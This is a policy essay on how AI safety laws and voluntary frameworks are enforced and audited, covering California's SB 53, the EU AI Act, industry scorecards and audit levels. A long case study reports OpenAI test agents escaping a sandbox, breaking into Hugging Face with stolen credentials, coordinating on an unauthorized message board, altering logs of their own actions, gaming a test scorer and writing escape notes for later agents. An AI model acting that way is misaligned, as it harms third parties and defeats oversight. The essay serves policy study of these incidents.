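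OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has one document to comply with the law and another for its own purposes. It reasonably explains that the laws define catastrophic risk differently and apply only above certain compute thresholds. But the split may also reduce its legal exposure. If another dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose today, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 doesn't bind it to the Preparedness Framework, though California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to what it publishes in that framework.

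Whether a separate compliance document counts as circumvention depends on the law's purpose. If the law was meant to make companies' existing promises binding, publishing a document with fewer promises circumvents it. If it was meant only to make every large developer publish a plan and follow it, Anthropic and OpenAI have done what the legislature asked.

Legal requirements can also lead a company to cover more risks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A year later, manipulation was one of four risk categories in the document OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The company has barely developed its assessment of this risk, but it might not have included the category without the new rules.

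### Scores across the industry

Watchdogs look for broken promises, so the individual cases they report can't show how well companies keep their promises in general. Three groups of researchers have instead scored many companies by a fixed method.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the eight commitments that leading companies made to the Biden administration, mostly in 2023. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outsiders to attack its models in search of weaknesses. They then looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%.

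Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies at zero. But a zero means only that the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some of the 16 mostly don't develop their own models. Similarly, a missing document under New York's hiring law doesn't necessarily mean a violation. High scores don't show that the promises changed what companies did, since a company may have already been doing what it promised.

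Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would have scored 51%.

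Low scores are unsurprising, because aviation had decades to develop its practices. How far companies fall short of what their competitors have already promised is more telling. The median score for plans to limit loss of control was 6%, and most companies described research they intended to do instead of safeguards they would apply. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

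The most recent ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence included public documents, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed.

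| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two studies rank the companies' frameworks almost identically, though Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on who does the grading. It doesn't show that the top-ranked companies keep their promises, because Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and the Future of Life Institute couldn't independently verify what companies reported.

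The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of its seven graders leads Encode, whose general counsel criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its panel may therefore be stricter than a randomly chosen group of experts. That would lower all the grades but wouldn't explain why Anthropic is so far ahead of xAI.

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

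### Do self-written rules get weaker?

Gallagher concludes from cases like these that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules." A company that keeps a burdensome promise falls behind competitors that made none, and its investors may not tolerate that for long. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. SB 53 may add to the pressure to promise less, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving the promise out.

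Four leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, which fits this prediction well because a pause is probably the most expensive promise in any framework. The overall grades give weaker support. The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in both its late 2025 index and its July index. Four of their grades fell, three stayed the same and one rose. But the July index added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and OpenAI's drop from C+ to C was so slight that the institute prints both grades in different places.

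Other evidence counts against a general decline. The same reviewers noted that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, and Anthropic committed to outside audits. If every company were moving toward the weakest rules, their scores should also be converging, but there is little sign of that. Companies have retreated from their most demanding commitments while adding to less demanding ones, which is a narrower claim than Gallagher's.

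A company's own rules can also lead it to pause work on a model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI paused work on its then-unreleased model Astra and moved it into isolated testing because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*). It released Astra about a month later. OpenAI had just had an embarrassing security incident, so it might have been careful even without a framework, but no law specifically required this costly pause.

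Nobody knows how often companies follow their own safety rules, because a test run on schedule rarely makes the news. Five disputed cases can't establish a rate of violations, and they come from companies that published enough for others to notice a possible violation. xAI had made both its threshold of 50% and its score of 71.9% available, so anyone could compare them, and OpenAI itself disclosed that its monitoring was inadequate. DeepSeek has published no framework, so no one can accuse it of breaking one. Ranking companies by the number of accusations against them would therefore favor those that disclose the least.

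The published rules have therefore been useful even where companies didn't follow them, because critics could cite them and companies had to explain themselves. But companies may also learn to avoid precise promises. xAI's numerical threshold for lying led to a clear accusation within days, whereas a promise to keep lying at an "acceptable" level would have been almost impossible to break.

### Who should write the standards?

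Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, considers SB 53's flexibility arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Stelling and colleagues cite a related point from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

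Stricter rules would also be hard to put into practice. In a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all depend on methods that don't exist yet. Regulators would need certified assessors as well, and training and certifying them would take years.

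Karnofsky's account can support either flexible rules or outside standards. Supporters of flexible rules can point out that a rigid threshold gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its own models. Supporters of outside standards can reply that this was a problem only because Anthropic did the measuring and its competitors had no such threshold. The second explanation seems more complete, because under flexible rules a company would still gain from underestimating its models whenever a high estimate would be expensive, and outsiders would find the underestimate harder to notice.

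Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent nonprofit supervised by a federal agency, sets the rules, so companies can't choose the ones auditors judge them by. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version of this for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

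Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it had complied, because the document requires so little. The Illinois audits will have the same weakness, because they would catch a company that skipped a promised test but not one that had stopped promising to run it.

Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest which standards could be written into law now. The best framework provisions on analyzing risk, such as defining how much risk is acceptable, would together score only 28%, so no company has a good method that a legislature could copy. The best governance provisions would together score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Companies could improve their governance by adopting practices that are well established in other industries, such as a senior risk officer, internal audits, and a board committee with the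 power to reverse a decision. These practices change much more slowly than AI. A law could require them of every large developer and leave the capability thresholds more flexible, which would answer most of Ball's objection.

A smaller reform would require companies to publish any change to their safety framework, or any new interpretation of it, before releasing a model it affects. SB 53 lets them publish a material change up to 30 days after making it. Under this reform, OpenAI would have had to explain what its disputed safeguards rule meant before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It could still have chosen the narrower reading, but critics and the Attorney General could have objected while there was time to add the safeguards.

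## How violations come to light and what regulators have done

Critics could accuse OpenAI and xAI of breaking their own safety rules because both companies had published the evidence. Regulators can't count on published evidence when a company hides a failure or doesn't notice it. The new laws had their first large test in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents attacked another company and OpenAI was slow to find out.

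### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and carry out actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for installing software packages.

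OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on July 21 that AI agents had found a previously unknown flaw in a service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly by using stolen credentials. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

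Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. The cybersecurity news site The Record explains in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it published the disclosure on July 16.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarizes OpenAI's later account of its side of the events. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack.

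OpenAI's accounts of this discovery differ, though in all of them Hugging Face noticed the attack first. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally." *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), is based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference in August. It says OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. California's attorney general says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI could have noticed something odd by itself and learned from Hugging Face what it meant.

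OpenAI might have caught the problem much earlier. The activity that led to the attack began in May, and the company conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive also seems to have been wrong. In July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the hacking test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations OpenAI asked to study the incident, found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI was probably just mistaken, but a regulator that relied on its first report would have misunderstood what the agents were doing.

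### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. When Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later asked the office to explain, a spokesperson said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

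Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury from a loss of control, or damage large enough to count as catastrophic. Nobody has reported either kind of harm from the Hugging Face attack.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except during a test designed to provoke such behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this exception applied to the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

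The exclusion is less clear than that. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used an OpenAI file-sharing system as an unauthorized message board, that 700 of them had joined the attack, and that some had altered the records of their own actions. Nobody had asked them to do this. But their deception was mainly aimed at an automatic scorer, not the staff who monitored them. The law also requires the deception to show materially increased catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the altered records.

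Even if the law had covered the attack, the report might have come too late to help. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. OpenAI found the evidence on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after it told the public. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23. Even a shorter deadline wouldn't have helped during the week in which OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. A developer with poor monitoring may never discover an incident, and so may never have to report it.

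The report might also have contained very little. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). OpenAI's account of the attack was 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's was 91.

Because the reports are exempt from the public records law, outsiders can't tell how many, if any, the state has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

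Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would also have required yearly outside audits. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the comment and had reason to defend the vetoed bill, but he also told KQED that SB 53, the compromise, was still a strong law.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

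On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, which would require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

A monitoring duty would address the main weakness that the attack revealed, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information." That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the hijacking of a website that held no secrets. Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of a German website. The definition also wouldn't cover an attack by agents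 on their own developer, and the attorney general says OpenAI's agents have gained administrator-level access to the company's critical systems.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the criticism that the proposal could burden OpenAI's smaller rivals. Monitoring thousands of agents costs money, and OpenAI already has to do it. The legislature could address this by applying the duty only to large frontier developers, as it did with most of SB 53.

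A broader definition would create more work for the Office of Emergency Services. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the office would receive 400 reports, most of them probably minor. It could manage them if developers listed minor cases briefly and wrote full reports only when an agent reached a system outside the company or disabled its monitoring.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. It also supported California bills on independent safety assessments and auditor standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The two auditor laws that California passed in September do not change the reporting threshold. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to work on.

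### California's investigation

METR and Redwood could not determine whether OpenAI had acted responsibly. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, though it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They disclosed these terms, and they had access to transcripts from about 1,300 agents. As far as the public knows, no regulator had obtained those transcripts by then. As in the Cruise case, investigators chosen by the company helped establish the facts, but someone else had to judge the company's conduct.

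On August 4, 2026, a group of 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that they wanted the notes that an agent had written for future agents on how to escape OpenAI's controls. Alabama then opened its own investigation.

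California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Bonta wants a court to order changes in how the company operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after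 the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

### Did OpenAI withhold information?

The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He objected that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI developer has identified. In the remarks the Associated Press quoted, he didn't discuss which documents OpenAI had handed over.

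Some evidence supports each side. OpenAI published far more about the attack than any law required, but it chose what to publish, and a subpoena is meant to obtain what a company hasn't chosen to share. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. So the investigation produced at least one important fact, though Bonta says the details are missing.

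By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the 80 losses of control may have ended inside the test environment, so the gap doesn't prove that the company hid the other 60 or so. Only the full list would show whether it did. The lawsuit may help Bonta get that list, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce evidence and penalize it for refusing.

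### Why the lawsuit relies on older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers a whole community, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger.

These laws avoid several of SB 53's limits, since Bonta doesn't have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident or that OpenAI's statements concerned a catastrophic risk. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told MLex (2026) that a state could build a false advertising case by comparing what OpenAI said about its safety practices with what it did. Safety frameworks and system cards can supply those statements, so transparency requirements may help regulators even when nobody enforces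 them directly.

The older laws have drawbacks as well. The usual penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is at most $2,500 per violation, so the total would be large only if a court counted many violations. Public nuisance cases can also take a long time. California cities and counties brought one against lead paint makers in 2000 and settled it in 2019. At that pace, OpenAI would have replaced the models in this case many times before a court ruled on them.

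As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a penalty under SB 53, which has been in force for only 11 months. A secret penalty is unlikely, because the attorney general has to file a civil lawsuit to obtain one. The complaint doesn't cite SB 53, but that doesn't mean OpenAI complied with it. Bonta could still bring a separate claim, for example over the Midas Project's allegations that Forlini reported in September.

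### The European Union's first requests

The European AI Office can request information from companies without waiting for an incident. On August 24, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, it sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, and to have prepared the necessary documents. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from the companies' side.

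The AI Office's requests for information can reveal violations that a complaint-based system would miss. New York City's enforcers, who mainly waited for complaints about hiring software, never found out which employers the law covered. A provider that has to tell the AI Office whether its model poses systemic risk can't stay silent, and it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The Office still has to find the providers it doesn't know about and check whether the answers it gets are true.

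That takes staff, and the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office as a whole is larger, and it can also consult its panel of outside experts. In the Hugging Face case, the agents exchanged 70,000 messages. If each took a minute to read, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read them all. The whole unit could finish in four days, but only by dropping all its other work. This comparison exaggerates the problem because software can do much of the sorting, but the messages came from just one incident at one company.

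### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes?

By October the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which in the Act means planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI had planned for its agents to stay inside the laboratory, so their escape onto the internet doesn't seem to fit that meaning. A court could still read the phrase more broadly in light of the law's purpose, since an escaped agent is more dangerous to the public than most planned trials.

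The EU's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the prototype. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, and the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model as part of one lifecycle. If the preview was available in the EU, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks when the attack began. The prototype led the attack, but OpenAI never released it. OpenAI could also point out that the Commission had no power to impose fines until August 2, about three weeks after the attack.

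The European rules on incident reports seem better suited to such an event than California's. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, as OpenAI has, promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved, even if nobody has died. But the promise covers the same models as the Act, so the dispute over unreleased models affects it too.

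### Employees as a source of detection

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim. A skipped test or a false statement in a system card has no immediate victim, and SB 53 includes no routine inspections. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

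Research on corporate fraud suggests that tips can be important. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the company's own management hadn't revealed, employees exposed 17%, journalists and the regulators of particular industries about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator, about 7%.

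Employees did better at catching fraud than the people whose job it was, but they still missed most of it. They often had the best information, but also a strong reason to keep quiet. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to expose fraud. Under a federal law, someone who reveals fraud against the government can receive a share of what the government recovers. The law applies mostly to industries that sell to the government, such as health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

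The study is limited to frauds that someone discovered. A later paper by the same researchers, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), estimates how many stay hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. The paper compares these companies with others and estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. Accounting has had mandatory audits and public standards for decades, so there is little reason to expect a higher rate in AI.

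### Whistleblower protection in California and the EU

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

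*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed these protections. The final law, SB 53, covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose an engineer who maintained OpenAI's software package service had noticed strange traffic in May. If safety wasn't part of her job, SB 53 would not protect her for reporting it. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported suspected lawbreaking to the government, but not if she reported a danger that was legal.

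An employee's protection also depends on whom they tell. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays its whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, a whistleblower whose report led to SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would receive at most $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. A meaningful reward would require higher fines or a separate fund.

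The AI Office has set up its own whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on others' models. Employees can use the whistleblower tool to reach a regulator that can demand documents from their employer. But most leading developers do their research in the United States, and European rules against retaliation may not help an employee in San Francisco who loses her job.

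### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, less than two weeks after California's subpoena, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

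The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

No outside body has published findings on who is right, and both accounts could be true. AI developers have good reason to protect confidential information, since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. The researchers could have broken a real rule, and OpenAI could still have enforced it more strictly because of what they shared or with whom. To find out, an investigator would need to see the messages to METR and compare this case with how OpenAI treated similar breaches by employees who didn't work on safety.

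The three employees were probably eligible for protection under SB 53 because they worked on safety. But the law might not protect them if OpenAI fired them for what they told METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. This is a serious gap, since outside evaluators are one of the few sources of independent information about frontier models. A legislature could close it by protecting good-faith communication with any evaluator the company has already given access to. This would add little risk of exposing company secrets, because such evaluators already work under confidentiality terms.

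Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up. Employees considering a report know that three safety researchers lost their jobs after a dispute involving an outside evaluator, but they can't see the company's internal investigation.

### Detection, speed and capacity so far

The Hugging Face attack came to light quickly, partly because the victim happened to be a technology company with its own security team and the agents took more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems. A less capable victim may take much longer to learn of an attack. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

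Regulators responded faster than in most of the older scandals, though much more slowly than AI companies release models.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after July 13, when the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | July 16 | 3 |
| OpenAI finds evidence that its agents did it | July 20 | 7 |
| OpenAI tells the public | July 21 | 8 |
| Fifteen states tell OpenAI to preserve records | August 4 | 22 |
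| OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | August 26 | 44 |
| California serves its subpoena | September 30 | 79 |
| California sues | November 16 | 126 |

Volkswagen hid the cause of its cars' emissions for 17 months after the first suspicious road tests, while California sued OpenAI after about four. But OpenAI had identified itself as the attacker, so Bonta didn't have to find out who was responsible. Investigating a company that denied everything would have taken longer. Even this fast lawsuit came too late to affect OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, before the subpoena.

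There is less evidence about regulators' capacity to investigate. California could assign eight lawyers under Attorney General Bonta to the complaint, but lawyers can't tell from a redacted message whether a sandbox was safe. They depended heavily on reports that OpenAI had commissioned or written. The EU has a small technical staff and the legal power to investigate directly, but it has not yet announced a finding against any developer under these rules.

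One well-documented attack doesn't show how many violations go unnoticed. The public knows about this case because Hugging Face caught the agents and OpenAI then admitted that they were its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases of agents entering systems without permission. Other developers may have disclosed none because their agents are better controlled, because nobody has caught the agents, or because the companies have kept the incidents to themselves. Current American laws give regulators no routine way to tell which explanation is correct.

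## Technical means of checking a company's claims

The access a company grants is the first limit on how much an outsider, such as California's attorney general in the OpenAI case, can verify independently.

### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose a developer states in a system card that it ran its biological weapons test before release and that the model scored too low to be dangerous. An auditor with "black-box" access, who can only send the model questions and read its answers, can run a similar test and see whether the score is plausible. But a low score may just mean that the model refused to answer or that a filter blocked its answers. To learn what the model could do if those safeguards failed, the auditor needs a version without them.

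The auditor can learn more from the model's weights and its internal activity while it runs. For example, the auditor could briefly train the model on problems similar to those in the test. If its score jumped from 20% to 80% after a handful of examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already, and the first score was too low. Recent models often identify a situation as a likely test and may behave differently when they do, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it seems, even when the company is honest.

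To check whether the company ran its test before the release, the auditor needs dated test logs, records of the release decision, and interviews with the people who made it. Even full access to the model can't show this.

A correct finding about one model can also mislead people about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits, calls this an "abstraction error." An auditor might approve a company's main chatbot while the company uses a riskier model internally. The company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Or it might protect the public product well but leave the weights easy to steal, which would let a thief run the model without the safeguards.

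### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), according to how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

| Level | Access and duration | What it would probably catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, a few documents; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
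| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews; months | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; hidden models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, records and staff; several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
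| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus verified hardware and unannounced inspections; continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor could rerun the weapons test and notice that the published score was far too low, but would accept the company's word about when it ran the test. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and read its release records. If the company had run the weapons test five times and published only the lowest score, this auditor would probably find out, as long as the weapons test was one of those repeated.

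Suppose the company had also trained a second model and never tested it. An AAL-2 auditor might never hear of this model. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any part of the company and compares the company's records with the computing power it used, so a large second model would be hard to hide. AAL-4 accounts for the possibility that the company falsifies those records too. Several independent teams would check the hardware, and employees could earn rewards for reporting undeclared computing power.

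In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The Illinois law doesn't specify a level of assurance. Its auditors can see internal records, as they would at AAL-2, but they might use that access only to check paperwork.

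Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain. Several of them work for organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits. But even if the true costs were several times higher, a large developer could afford them. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. A shortage of qualified auditors and worries about trade secrets are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

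### Is the tested model the one in use?

An audit provides little information about the public product if the company gives the auditor a different model from the one its customers use. The simplest check is to give both models the same prompts many times and compare the answers. Suppose the audited model, when prompted to pick a number from one to ten, returns seven 40% of the time. If the public service returns seven in only 25% of 1,000 tries, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, because random variation in a sample that size is usually no more than about three percentage points.

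Substitution is harder to detect when a company replaces only some of the answers. If a different model handled a tenth of the requests, the share of sevens would fall only from 40% to 38.5%, which could easily be chance. An auditor would need many more queries or a more sensitive test.

*CertClaim* (2026) describes several ways to identify a model from outside, including comparing its answers statistically, looking for errors it makes repeatedly, and watching which software tools it picks when several would do. All of them compare the service with the claimed model in a single configuration. But honest companies also change how they run a model, and the same model can look like a different one if the company rewrites the model's standing instructions or changes how random its answers are.

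*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for such changes. It looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to produce at any level of randomness. The study collected 143,955 responses from commercial services running two openly available models with about 30 billion parameters each. The test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model handled a tenth of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

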